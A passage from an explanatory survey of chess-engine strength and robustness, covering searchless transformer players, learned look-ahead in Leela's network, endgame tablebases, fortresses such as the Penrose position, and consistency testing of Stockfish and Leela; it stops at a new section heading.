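The study's main aim was to train a strong player that never searched. The DeepMind team had Stockfish score every legal move in the positions from 10 million online games, which gave 15.3 billion examples. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these scores. By playing the move with the highest predicted score, it reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. In the team's own tournament, its rating was 2299, about the same as Leela's policy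 and about 400 points below the Stockfish searches it had learned to imitate.

On Lichess, too, its rating was only 2299 when it played other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do. They also note that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that people tend to resign hopeless games while programs play on. Playing on mattered because the transformer had trouble finishing games. Once many moves scored close to 100%, it switched between plans, so the team let Stockfish choose among the top five moves whenever all five looked completely winning.

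The model in "Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" played its first five moves on Lichess with some randomness, so that opponents could not simply replay a winning game. The researchers still could not rule out that opponents would find weaknesses through extensive repeated play. The model's rating of 2895 is little evidence either way, because it came from games against people who mostly played it casually.

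Later searchless networks were stronger and needed much less computation. In 2024, a network by Monroe and Chalmers matched the transformer's score on chess puzzles and beat its rating with a thirtieth of the computation. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) then reached a rating of 2374 with the policy alone, using less than 2% of the computation, and 2466 with the value output.

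Chessformer's main novelty is how it represents the relationships between squares. In language, nearby words usually matter most, but for a bishop, a far corner may matter more than the square next to it, and a row of blocked pawns can change that. The network therefore condenses the position into a short summary and uses this to blend learned templates, each of which specifies how strongly every square should attend to every other. In small networks of about 4 million parameters, the method gained 83 Elo over the simplest alternative.

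The team also tested whether the improvement remained when the engine used search. They gave Leela either a Chessformer with 191 million parameters or an older convolutional network with 195 million, and played 2,000 games at each of three time limits. Chessformer won by 112, 111 and 105 Elo. By comparison, Stockfish gained about 46 Elo in the 14 months between versions 16 and 17. Leela also used networks of this kind when it finished ahead of Stockfish in three Top Chess Engine Championship events.

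Without search, the gap between the same two networks was almost 300 Elo. The tests used different opponents and openings, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the smaller gap with search is consistent with search already correcting many of the older network's mistakes.

### Look-ahead inside Leela's network

A network that plays this well without search might simply recognise many patterns, or it might work out future moves internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for signs of such look-ahead in a Leela transformer with 109 million parameters. They collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker one did not. In their main example, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and a rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, h4 should affect its choice of the knight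 move, even though the rook only moves there two half-moves later.

To test this, the researchers made a small change to the board, such as moving one piece, that altered the best move. They ran the network on the changed board and copied its internal numbers, one square at a time, into a run on the original board. Copying the numbers for the square of the third half-move could sharply reduce the network's confidence in the right move. At one layer, the average effect was equivalent to a fall from 50% to 13%. Copying the numbers for most other squares had far less effect.

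They also found an attention head that often passed information from the square of the third half-move back to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in this head to zero had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the third half-move from the network's internal numbers. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% when they used an untrained network.

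Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found faint traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh half-move. When Cruz disrupted the squares that mattered for one good continuation, the network often switched to another, which suggests that it evaluates more than one line. The results varied a lot with the type of position, and both studies used puzzles in which looking ahead was especially likely to help. Still, they mean that a network playing without a programmed search can use look-ahead it learned in training.

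The network sometimes favors the right move at an earlier layer but plays a different one. Sandmann and colleagues read off which move it would choose if it stopped at each of its 15 layers. They found 8,648 puzzles where this happened and called them forgotten puzzles. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87% of them, and in 68% the network played a quiet move instead. The signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had described were still there.

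The researchers suspected that the later layers had learned to prefer safe moves. When they adjusted the network's internal numbers so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 72% of the forgotten puzzles. The training method did not favor caution in these positions, because the search that produces Leela's training targets gave the correct move an average of 93% of its visits when the researchers ran it. Caution presumably helps in most positions, and the network also applied it in some where it was wrong.

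Measures of average strength don't reveal this kind of error. In a tournament between the layers, the second-last layer's preferred moves earned a rating of 1670, and the full network's earned 2268. The final layer made the network almost 600 points stronger, but also made it discard winning moves it had already found.

### From strength to robustness

Adding search back corrects nearly all of these errors. Sandmann and colleagues gave Leela different amounts of search on the forgotten puzzles and counted how often it played the correct first move:

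| Positions searched | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct first move | 0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |

The first figure is zero because of how the puzzles were selected. In the Chessformer matches, a graphics card ran about 20,000 simulations a second, and at that speed 2,048 take about a tenth of a second. This fits Andrew Tang's win in 2018, when Leela had almost no time and lost its queen to a two-move trick. To beat a modern engine with a short tactic that fools its network, a player would need the engine to be extremely short of time.

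Search worked here because the network's evaluation became more accurate once the correct move was played. Its estimated chance of winning was 22% on average before the move and 76% after it, so the search only had to try the move to find that it was good. The training search missed the solution in 49 of the 8,648 puzzles. In most of those, the value output rated the position after the correct move as lost, so the search spent few visits on that move, as in the PUCT example.

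An error can also persist beyond the depth that any search can reach. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game in which Leela built a fortress and drew against Stockfish. Even after examining 11 billion positions, Stockfish had scored the position as if it were seven pawns ahead. An attacker could also exploit Stockfish's reductions, which shorten its search of some moves, by looking for replies that seem pointless at first and whose benefit appears only beyond the shortened search.

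The Elo gains from NNUE, faster search and Chessformer do not show how easy such errors are to exploit, because they come from games in which neither side had studied the other for weaknesses. Two versions of the same engine may share a mistaken judgement, which may not hurt the results of either, and the rating difference will not reveal it. The forgotten puzzles are closer to what an attacker would look for, because the researchers selected them for the network's failures. But nobody had to steer Leela into those positions, since they came from a puzzle collection. An exploit needs a position that the engine misjudges even after a long search, and a way of reaching it that the engine does not avoid.

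Someone has to train or prepare a dedicated opponent to measure how well an engine resists one, as Timbers and colleagues did for their copy of AlphaZero. The studies of Leela's network and the Chessformer matches did not include such an opponent. Leela's design alone also can't explain why chess engines seem harder to exploit, since KataGo shares it and still lost to the adversary.

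## What do endgame tablebases add to a chess engine?

Chess engines can use endgame tablebases, which are databases of positions and their results under perfect play. KataGo has no such resource. Captures gradually empty a chessboard, and people have computed the results for almost every position with seven or fewer pieces, counting kings and pawns. With the right tables, an engine can look up the result of such a position instead of estimating it, but this now adds almost nothing to a top engine's rating.

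### Working backwards from checkmate

*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, credits Richard Bellman and Ken Thompson with early work on endgame databases. Programs build them by retrograde analysis, which starts from finished games:

1. The program lists every legal arrangement of the chosen pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move. It marks a position as lost if the player to move is checkmated.
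2. From each lost position, it takes back every move that could have led there. In each of those earlier positions, the player to move can win by playing that move, so the program marks them as won.
3. From each won position, it again takes back every move that could have led there. An earlier position is lost only if all its moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent.
4. It repeats the last two steps until it finds no new wins or losses. Everything left is a draw.

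*Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) describes an efficient way to carry out step 3. For each position, the program keeps a count of the moves not yet shown to lose. Each time a move turns out to lose, the count falls by one, and when it reaches zero the position is lost.

*Compressed Game Solving* (2024) writes the procedure in terms of sets. Let $W_i$ and $L_i$ be the positions that the player to move wins or loses within $i$ half-moves. In chess, $L_0$ contains the checkmates, $W_0$ is empty, and

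$$W_{i+1} = \{p : \text{some move from } p \text{ leads into } L_i\}$$

$$L_{i+1} = L_0 \cup \{p : p \text{ is unfinished and every move from } p \text{ leads into } W_i\}$$

The word "unfinished" excludes stalemate, where the player to move has no legal move but is not in check. Without it, a stalemate would count as a loss, because a condition on "every move" is trivially true when there are no moves.

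King and rook against king is a simple example. In the table below, the white king stays on b6, and each row follows from the ones above it.

| Half-moves to mate | To move | Black king | White rook | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Black | b8 | d8 | Checkmate |
| 1 | White | b8 | d1 | Moving the rook to d8 gives mate |
| 2 | Black | c8 | d1 | The only legal move is to b8 |
| 3 | White | c8 | h1 | Moving the rook to d1 reaches the previous row |
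| 4 | Black | b8 | h1 | Both legal moves lose |

In the last row, Black can move to a8 or c8, so the count starts at two. Moving to a8 allows mate at once, so the count drops to one early. The program can mark the position as lost only after it has found White's win against the move to c8. If Black can instead capture an undefended rook, the capture leaves only the kings and the game is a draw.

*Computer-Assisted Proving of Combinatorial Conjectures Over Finite Domains* (Janičić, Marić and Maliković, 2018) counts 399,112 legal positions with a white king and rook against a black king, of which 175,168 have White to move. White can mate in one move from 1,512 of those and in two from another 4,676. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Chess (King-Rook vs. King)* (1994) lists the longest win as 16 moves.

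### Seven pieces and the 50-move rule

The most widely used tables are in the Syzygy format, which Ronald de Man designed. Bojun Guo finished generating the seven-piece set in 2018, on machines that included one with 384 processor threads and more than a terabyte of memory. In *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, revoof reports that the set covers 423,836,835,667,331 positions and takes up 18.4 terabytes, or about a third of a bit per position. In the longest win, Black can hold out for 1,034 half-moves before White makes a winning capture.

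In a real game, the 50-move rule would make that win a draw. Syzygy tables therefore distinguish five outcomes: win, draw, loss, "cursed win" and "blessed loss". In a cursed win, a player could force mate if the 50-move rule didn't make the game a draw first. A blessed loss is the same position from the other player's side.

Syzygy tablebases have two files for each combination of pieces. One gives the outcome, and the other gives the distance to the next capture or pawn move, which resets the 50-move count. Syzygy uses this distance rather than the distance to checkmate because a player who always took the shortest route to checkmate might go too long without a capture or pawn move. According to *Syzygy endgame tablebase probing*, in the documentation for the python-chess programming library, the tables leave out positions where castling is still possible, the outcome file assumes that the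 count has just been reset, and the distance can be off by one half-move. An engine that wastes a move when a win is close to the 50-move limit can therefore still turn it into a draw.

### Eight pieces

Chess has about 38 quadrillion legal positions with eight pieces, roughly 90 times as many as with seven. Lichess' *Op1*, published in February 2026, describes a partial eight-piece tablebase that Marc Bourzutschky computed and Niklas Fiekas helped put online. It covers positions where at least one white pawn and one black pawn stand in each other's way on the same file, except those where one side has only a king and a pawn. The covered positions make up 1.3% of all eight-piece positions but about half of those that people reach in practice, because such pawn pairs often survive from the start of the game. The files take up about 69 terabytes.

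The restriction greatly reduces the work. To solve a position with pawns, the program needs the results of the positions that follow promotion, so a complete set has to begin with all the endings without pawns, then those with one pawn, and so on. Two pawns that block each other cannot promote until something is captured, and any capture leads to a seven-piece position that is already solved. If another pawn promotes without a capture, the blocked pair remains, so the position is still in the restricted set.

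At move 66 in the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov, only one move, a bishop retreat to the corner, would have held the draw. Analysts took about thirty years to show this convincingly, and the new tables confirm it instantly.

Lichess does not expect a complete eight-piece set in the foreseeable future. De Man, posting as syzygy (2026) in *Tablebase suggestion*, estimates that the largest tables without pawns would need a computer with 37.2 terabytes of shared memory, at one byte per position. Some nine-piece positions with two blocked pairs are already solved.

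### Looking up results during a search

An engine can use tables well before the game reaches seven pieces. If a line in its search leads to a position in the tables, the exact result replaces the evaluation function's estimate. Stockfish scores a win it finds this way as 200 pawns minus a hundredth of a pawn for each half-move it takes to reach the table position. A score of 199.50 means Stockfish has found a forced route to a won table position 50 half-moves away.

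When the position on the board is in the tables, the engine first discards every move that would give up a win or a draw. According to Stockfish's *Syzygy tablebases*, it then searches the remaining moves for the shortest mate.

Lookups take time, especially if the engine has to read from a slow disk, so tables could in principle make an engine weaker. The Stockfish developers measured the overall effect by playing versions with six-piece tables against the same versions without them, at ten seconds per player plus a tenth of a second per move. Stockfish's *Useful data* gives these gains, each with an error of about 1.5 Elo:

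| Stockfish version | 6 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 17.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo gain from tables | 14.5 | 15.8 | 16.2 | 15.8 | 7.2 | 11.1 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

The gain from tablebases roughly halved when Stockfish 12 introduced NNUE, and by version 17.1 it was too small to distinguish from zero in 50,000 games. This is probably because the engine now plays the endings they cover almost perfectly without them. Even a development version of Stockfish 10 gained nothing from four-piece tables and only about 9 Elo from five-piece ones, compared with 20 from six-piece ones.

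Seven-piece tables do not seem to change this. In *7 piece tablebase gain for Stockfish*, Uski reposts the results of a test from September 2025 that kept 8.5 terabytes of tables in memory. Over 38,184 games at a minute per player, the tables added 1.8 Elo, with an error of 1.5. Six-piece tables take up a small fraction of that space, though another forum member thought the test had used only those.

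These tests may understate the value of the tables. The tests start from openings that already favor one side, and Jörg Oster, replying to Uski (2025) in *Brand-new Stockfish tablebase test*, wondered whether that affected the result. Oster also noted that endgame knowledge has always been hard to measure. A rare ending that an engine always misplays would barely affect these averages, even if an opponent could aim for it.

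### Leela's mistakes against exact results

The tables can also reveal how often an engine goes wrong without them. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela on three- and four-piece endings, using every position in which the choice of move could affect the result. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. Slow wins were fine. These are the figures for a strong network, first with the policy alone and then with 400 simulations a move:

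| Ending (each side also has a king) | Positions | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn against nothing | 8,596 | 5 | 0 |
| Queen against nothing | 20,743 | 0 | 0 |
| Rook against nothing | 24,692 | 0 | 0 |
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 |
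| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 |

Overall, the network alone made a mistake in 0.23% of positions, or about one in 435. With search, the rate fell to about one in 29,000. In won positions where each side had a pawn, the error rate fell from 0.0102% with 400 simulations to 0.0033% with 800 and 0.0015% with 1,600.

Haque and colleagues also tested a network from very early in training. It made mistakes in about 10% of positions without search and 0.8% with a search of 400 simulations. The strong network made fewer mistakes without search than this weak one did with it, so in these endings training reduced mistakes more than this small amount of search did.

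Some errors took many simulations to correct. In one position, White has a king on c4 and a pawn on c7, and Black has a king on a5 and a rook on b4, giving check. Moving the king to d3 or d5 wins, but moving it to c3 only draws. Leela's policy and value outputs both favored c3, and the search took about 12,000 simulations to choose a winning move. In another position, the policy slightly preferred the winning move, but a search of up to 1,600 simulations chose a drawing one because the value output was wrong. The search switched to the winning move at around 2,700 simulations. At the speed of the Chessformer matches, even 12,000 simulations take less than a second, so an engine with normal thinking time would probably avoid both errors.

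The network also made more mistakes in positions whose distance from mate was rare for that ending. This may be because it saw too few of them in training, but the researchers did not check how often they came up.

A newer study, *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023), includes Stockfish and some five-piece endings. Without search, Stockfish 15.1 made mistakes in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, while Leela made them in 1.32% and 1.07%. The researchers set both engines to a rating of 2850, far below what they can reach, so these rates are weak evidence of how either plays at full strength.

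Some of Stockfish's mistakes were elementary. With a queen and rook against a lone pawn, it failed to choose a winning move in 0.26% of won positions, and in 87% of those failures White was attacking the pawn. Stockfish's network normally works with a search that examines captures, so the network may never have needed to learn to spot them itself. When Sadmine and colleagues let the engines search 400 positions in the four sets of endings where they had differed most, both made far fewer mistakes, though Leela still made fewer than Stockfish.

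### Positions with more pieces

Apart from the technical limits above, an attacker cannot make an engine with tablebases give away a won or drawn seven-piece position. No amount of testing could guarantee this. But if the engine enters the ending in a lost position, the tables can only help it resist for longer.

Most of a chess game takes place far outside this range. A game starts with 32 pieces, and a position with 20 needs at least 13 captures before the tables apply. In *question about syzygy probing*, the programmer elcabesa found that an engine had looked up fewer than 1% of the positions in one of its searches. Blocked positions like the one in Nakamura's win over Rybka are even further outside the range, because no sequence of exchanges leads to a solved ending. Checkers programs could rely on databases much more, partly because each side starts with only 12 pieces.

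Engines also seem hard to exploit without tables. Stockfish comes with none, and its *UCI & Commands* lists their location as empty by default, so a freshly downloaded copy plays without them. Since such a copy is almost as strong as one with tables, its resistance to exploits with 20 or 30 pieces on the board must come from its search and evaluation.

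## Which chess positions do engines still misjudge?

Engines still misjudge many fortresses, some positions where a piece is permanently trapped, and some wins that depend on a long and unlikely sequence of moves. They also sometimes give different scores to positions that are equivalent under the rules. Only a few of these errors have worsened an engine's result in a real game, and nobody is known to have turned one into a repeatable way of winning.

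### Why a fortress looks like a win

*Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) collects positions that confuse chess programs. In one, each side has seven pawns, which block each other completely, and Black also has a rook. The rook can break in only through White's first rank. When it gets there, the white king has no legal move but is not in check, so the game is drawn by stalemate.

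An evaluation function that counts material puts Black about five pawns ahead. A neural network can learn exceptions, but Stockfish's first network learned from scores from moderate-depth searches, which would often have made the same mistake.

Search normally corrects a bad evaluation by finding a line in which the advantage disappears. In a fortress, the side with less material can hold the draw just by waiting, so almost every line ends in a position much like the one it started from. If the attacker starts a rook ahead, they are still a rook ahead at the end of these lines and the engine still gives them a high score, so searching further doesn't correct the error.

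The rules eventually end the game. A player can claim a draw when a position occurs for the third time, but a side with several free pieces can avoid repetition for a long time. The 50-move rule takes 100 half-moves to apply, and it doesn't lower the engine's score until the search can reach the end of that count.

A fortress is of limited use to an opponent who wants to exploit an engine. If chess is a draw with perfect play, holding a fortress gains the opponent nothing beyond that result. To win, the opponent needs the engine to wreck its own position rather than accept the draw, as Rybka did against Nakamura in 2008. An engine can also lose by failing to build a fortress when it is worse, but its opponent must first get the better position.

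### The Penrose position

The best-known test of this weakness comes from the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, who hoped it would show something about how human thinking differs from a computer's. White has a king on e2 and pawns on a2, b3, c4 and c6. Black has a king, a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns. The position is a draw, even though Black is 29 points ahead by the usual count (queen 9, rook 5, bishop 3, pawn 1).

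Black's king, queen and rooks are stuck behind their own pawns on the left of the board, and those pawns cannot move either. Black can move only the bishops, which all travel on dark squares. White's pawns all stand on light squares, so the bishops can never attack them. The bishops also cannot check a king on a light square or stop it from moving diagonally to the next one. If White keeps moving the king between light squares away from the blocked corner, Black cannot make progress.

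White has seven legal moves. The four king moves all draw. The other three, capturing either rook with a pawn or pushing the pawn on c6, lose because they open the wall. Positions may not repeat soon, since Black can place three bishops on the free dark squares in 2,600 different ways.

Zahavy and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, built a set of 53 positions from this puzzle, a similar one by Penrose, variations on both, and other fortresses. Some of the variations suggest that the number of free pieces matters. A web version of Stockfish, running below full strength, correctly scored the original puzzle as a draw when Black had only one bishop, but not when Black had two.

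A program passes a position in this 53-position set if its score after searching is close to the true result. The set therefore tests the program's scores rather than its choice of moves. Since 46 of the positions are draws, a program that scored every position as a draw would pass 87% of them.

The researchers wanted to know whether a varied team of AlphaZero players would do better than one. They trained a single network to play as ten different players, with an extra input to tell it which one to be. Nine of the players earned a small reward for putting their pieces on different squares from the others, and the tenth was trained only to win. These are the shares of the set that each program passed:

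| Program | Shorter search | Longer search |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | 30.4% | 32.2% |
| Stockfish 15 | 42.3% | 56.6% |
| Crystal 4.1 | 54.5% | 58.5% |
| AlphaZero | 40.9% | 45.3% |
| Team, player trained only to win | 40.9% | 50.3% |
| Team, player chosen by a rule | 41.5% | 49.7% |
| Team, at least one player right | 43.4% | 54.7% |

Stockfish and Crystal had 2 or 20 minutes per position on 16 processor threads, while the AlphaZero programs ran 1 million or 100 million simulations. With the longer search, at least one member of the varied AlphaZero team was right in 29 positions, compared with 24 for ordinary AlphaZero. But that count requires knowing the answers. When a rule used the search results to choose a player, the team did no better than the player trained only to win, because the rule could not reliably identify the correct scores.

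Crystal is a version of Stockfish by Joseph Ellis that includes code for detecting fortresses and prunes less aggressively. It scored 12 percentage points higher than Stockfish 15 with two minutes per position, but only 2 points higher with twenty minutes, so a longer search could provide much of the same gain. Even with twenty minutes, Crystal failed 22 of the 53 positions. This comparison is from 2023, and Stockfish has since reached version 19, so it doesn't show how large the gap is in 2026. Stockfish's testing may reject code like this, partly because the benefits have to outweigh any harm to play in ordinary games.

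A second experiment tested whether a network can learn to recognize fortresses. A version of AlphaZero, trained with a faster setup that produced weaker players, passed fewer than 4% of the positions. The researchers then trained it again, starting half of its practice games from the puzzle positions without giving it the solutions, and it passed 96%. It reached 100% after several more changes, the last of which was to start some practice games with the 50-move count already at up to 80 of its 100 half-moves. This result fits the explanation above, since the last change brought the draw much closer.

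AlphaZero could learn particular fortresses by practicing them, but there is little sign that it learned what they have in common. After training on 36 of the positions, it was tested on a new kind of fortress, the original Penrose position and its variations. It passed only 2 out of 17, although 15 of them were draws. When the researchers split the set at random instead, it passed 15 out of 17, but always answering "draw" would have given about the same score.

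No opponent could realistically steer an engine into the Penrose position. Black needs three bishops on dark squares, so two of them must be promoted pawns, and players almost always promote to a queen. An engine playing Black would only produce a wrong evaluation, because no move wins. An engine playing White could lose by capturing a rook, and AlphaZero's policy gave that capture the same probability as every other legal move.

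### Fortresses and trapped pieces in real games

Some fortresses arise in real games. The DeepMind set includes a position from a 1970 game between Petrosian and Hazai, in which Hazai was losing with Black and offered his queen. Petrosian took it, and Hazai then blocked the whole board and drew. An engine that counted the extra queen but missed the fortress could make the same mistake and draw a winning position.

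Something similar happened to Stockfish in its fortress draw with Leela in the 23rd Computer Chess Championship, an engine tournament on Chess.com. Monroe and Chalmers, who trained the network Leela was using, report that Leela's position was lost before it built the fortress. At one point, only a single king move would hold the draw. Their largest network, a close relative of the one in the game, gave this move a 93% probability and put the chance of a draw at 76%. Stockfish scored itself 7 pawns ahead after searching 11 billion positions, and its score stayed above 3 for more than 100 moves. A score of 3 normally means at least a 99% chance of winning.

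If Leela's position really was lost beforehand, Stockfish's misjudgment turned a win into a draw. An opponent trying to repeat this would have to survive a losing position against Stockfish just to get a draw.

In a more damaging game from the 21st championship, Leela, playing Black, pushed a pawn to b4 and trapped a white rook on b3. Monroe and Chalmers' largest network ranked this move first and rated Black's position slightly better. When they removed White's b2 pawn, giving the rook a way out, the network no longer favored the move, even though Black now had more material. Stockfish had searched hundreds of millions of positions, but its score didn't favor Black until several moves later, and Leela won.

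Grandmasters noticed around 1990 that programs overvalued trapped pieces, so this is an old weakness in a much stronger engine. It is also more useful to an attacker than a fortress, because Stockfish entered the position during a normal game, scored it too highly and lost. But the opponent was one of the few programs as strong as Stockfish, and one game does not show that anyone can create such positions on purpose.

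People can still sometimes draw against engines by reaching a blocked position. Zahavy and colleagues mention that Nakamura drew this way against a program called Mittens.

Leela has trouble with fortresses too. The same paper describes a 2021 study by the grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson, who tested several Leela networks on fortresses and on altered versions with pieces added or removed. Even after a million simulations, the best network did not solve all the positions. In many cases, Leela had hardly examined the correct move. In others it found the move but still misjudged the position, an error that does no harm as long as it keeps finding the right moves.

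### Plaskett's puzzle

Engines can also miss a win. A famous example is Plaskett's Puzzle, which Gijs van Breukelen composed in 1970. It is named after the English grandmaster James Plaskett, who showed it to players at a tournament in Brussels in 1987. Only Mikhail Tal, a former world champion, solved it. White gives up material, promotes pawns to pieces other than queens and forces checkmate. In the original position, Black could avoid checkmate but would still lose. Moving one black knight fixes this flaw.

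In *Chess AI*, Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021) tested Stockfish 14 on both versions using an ordinary processor. In the original, the engine reached a depth of 30 half-moves in 77 seconds. It scored White as 2.8 pawns behind, and the winning first move was not among its top five. After 18 minutes, at depth 39, it had found the move and scored White as 4 pawns ahead. In the corrected version, it took 24 minutes to find the forced mate.

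By then the engine was reporting a depth of 37, although the mate is only 30 half-moves away. The researchers attribute this to late move reductions, which make the engine search moves near the end of its list less deeply. On the third move, White has to give check with a bishop and let the black king take a knight. Other moves leave White with more material, so Stockfish probably put this one far down the list. If it searched the lines after the sacrifice seven half-moves less deeply, it would first reach the mate at a reported depth of 37.

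Leela failed for a different reason. Its policy gave the winning move a probability of 7.4% and a knight capture 15.8%. The sacrifices bring no visible benefit until the mate is complete, so no intermediate result steered the search back to the right line. Leela examined 60 million positions, 92.5% of them after the knight capture, and never found the mate. By the standards of a 2021 engine tournament, it had 34 times as much computing power as Stockfish.

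Given the first move, Leela found the mate after searching 5.5 million positions, while Stockfish needed about 500 million from the same point. Leela's network was therefore a much better guide than Stockfish's search order after the first move, but when Leela had to find that move itself, its search almost stopped exploring it.

In Van Breukelen's position, which is a composition, an engine playing White would miss a win, and one playing Black would evaluate itself as ahead despite facing a forced loss. To exploit this, an opponent would have to find a comparable combination that the engine misses and reach it from the opening. The tests used 2021 versions of both engines, so newer ones may solve the position faster.

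### Equivalent positions with different scores

Puzzles reveal only the mistakes that people think to look for. It is hard to check millions of ordinary positions, because nobody knows the correct score. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, compared an engine's scores with each other instead. If two positions must have the same value and the engine gives them very different scores, at least one score is wrong. They ran four tests:

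- **Rotation or reflection:** without pawns or castling, turning the board or reflecting it does not change the result.
- **Swapped sides:** giving White's position to Black and Black's to White, and changing who is to move, leaves the same player ahead.
- **Forced move:** if a player has only one legal move, playing it should not change the score.
- **Recommended move:** playing the engine's own choice should hardly change the score.

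For the rotation test, the researchers generated random positions with eight pieces. For the other three, they used positions from the middle of master-level games. They put all scores on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The table gives the share of positions where the two scores differed by more than 0.1 or more than 0.5:

| Test | Positions | Leela, over 0.1 | Leela, over 0.5 | Stockfish 15.1, over 0.1 | Stockfish 15.1, over 0.5 |
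|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% | 5.6% | 1.8% |
| Swapped sides | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% | 15.3% | 0.9% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | 7.3% | 0.8% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% | 15.8% | 1.1% |

Stockfish's scores convert to a certain win or loss much sooner than Leela's, which exaggerates the differences between them, so the results do not show that Leela is the more reliable engine.

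Both engines were also searching very little. For each test position, Leela ran 400 simulations and Stockfish examined 81,000 positions, which made the two about equally strong. At the speed of the Chessformer matches, 400 simulations take a fiftieth of a second. More search made Leela much more consistent. In the recommended-move test, its scores differed by more than 0.25 in 11.2% of positions without search, 0.2% with 400 simulations and 0.03% with 3,200.

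Most of these failures are only wrong evaluations, but one would have lost a game. In a position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move that allowed White to force mate. After that move, Leela put Black's chances at zero. An opponent could in principle reach a similar position, since this one came from a real game, but the example shows only what Leela chose after 400 simulations.

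Fluri and colleagues also searched for failures as an attacker would, using a genetic algorithm. It started with 1,000 random pawnless positions, kept those where rotating the board changed Leela's score the most, and combined and altered them to produce new ones. This time Leela ran 1,600 simulations per position. Rotation changed the score by more than 0.5 in 0.05% of randomly sampled positions, compared with 0.2%, 0.5% and 0.3% in three runs of the genetic algorithm.

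Small differences became less common, with about 9% of the algorithm's positions showing a difference above 0.05, compared with 15% of random positions. The algorithm was good at finding the worst errors, which random testing would mostly miss. However, it could place the pieces anywhere, while a real opponent has to reach such positions through legal moves against an engine that is playing to win.

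The researchers then tried to separate the effects of evaluation and search. Stockfish's old handwritten evaluation needed 4.1 million positions per search to play as well as the network did with 81,000. With that much search, it was more consistent than the network in most comparisons. When they cut its search to 81,000 positions, it lost this advantage and did much worse on rotated boards. They treat this as slight evidence that consistency depends more on the amount of search than on the quality of the evaluation.

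### Do the inconsistencies survive a longer search?

In metamorphic testing, software engineers change an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then check whether that effect occurs. Méndez, Benito Parejo and Núñez García (2023) applied this method to Stockfish 15 on more than 40,000 positions and found sizeable deviations from the expected results in every test, which they saw as evidence of faults in the engine.

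In 2025, Martin, Khelladi and colleagues repeated an earlier study in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* and reached a different conclusion. They got nearly the same numbers under the original conditions. When they swapped the two sides, the evaluation changed by more than a pawn in about 10% of positions. But in the original study the engine had searched only 10 half-moves ahead, and many of the positions were random arrangements or mating puzzles.

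Searching deeper, to 20 half-moves, made failures in the original collection slightly more common when the sides were swapped. On 21,000 positions from Lichess games, however, a search to the same depth left almost no differences in evaluation above 0.3 pawns. Stockfish 16, now three versions old, gave similar results. When the engine analyzed 200 realistic positions for up to 15 minutes each, the differences disappeared at some depth in every case.

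An engine's score at a single search depth can be misleading. In a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games, Stockfish 15 gave White a lead of 0.66 pawns when searching 20 half-moves deep. With the sides swapped, it gave the same player a lead of 2.17 pawns at that depth. The two scores agreed within the researchers' tolerance at 19 and 21 half-moves, and at every plotted depth from 25 to 30.

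Martin and colleagues traced most of the shallow differences to the order in which Stockfish lists its legal moves. Reflecting the board changes this order, and with it which moves Stockfish searches less deeply. Modifying the engine to list equivalent moves in the same order on both boards removed 95% of the differences in random positions and 64% in the Lichess positions at 10 half-moves.

At 20 half-moves, the same change removed only 10% and 5% of the differences completely, though it made about half of them negligible. Many of the largest remaining differences were in positions where the engine had found a forced mate on one board but not yet on the other. The researchers decided that the inconsistency was a normal effect of selective search, not a bug. A fix would slow Stockfish down without making it play better.

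An inconsistent score matters to an opponent only if it leads the engine to play a losing move. Stockfish keeps searching deeper until its time for the move runs out, so the error would have to persist through those deeper searches. Fortresses and trapped pieces are more promising targets, because Stockfish's errors there have persisted through searches of billions or hundreds of millions of positions.

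## What do engine matches and distributed testing contribute?

Stockfish's developers test nearly every change in thousands of games against the current version, and the engine then plays its strongest rivals in tournaments. These games reveal weaknesses that lose points against strong opponents, but they do little to improve play in fortresses and other rare positions, which seldom affect a result. Correspondence players, who are allowed to use engines and can take days over a move, also keep trying to beat opponents who have engines. Almost all games in their top events are now draws.

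### How a change gets into Stockfish

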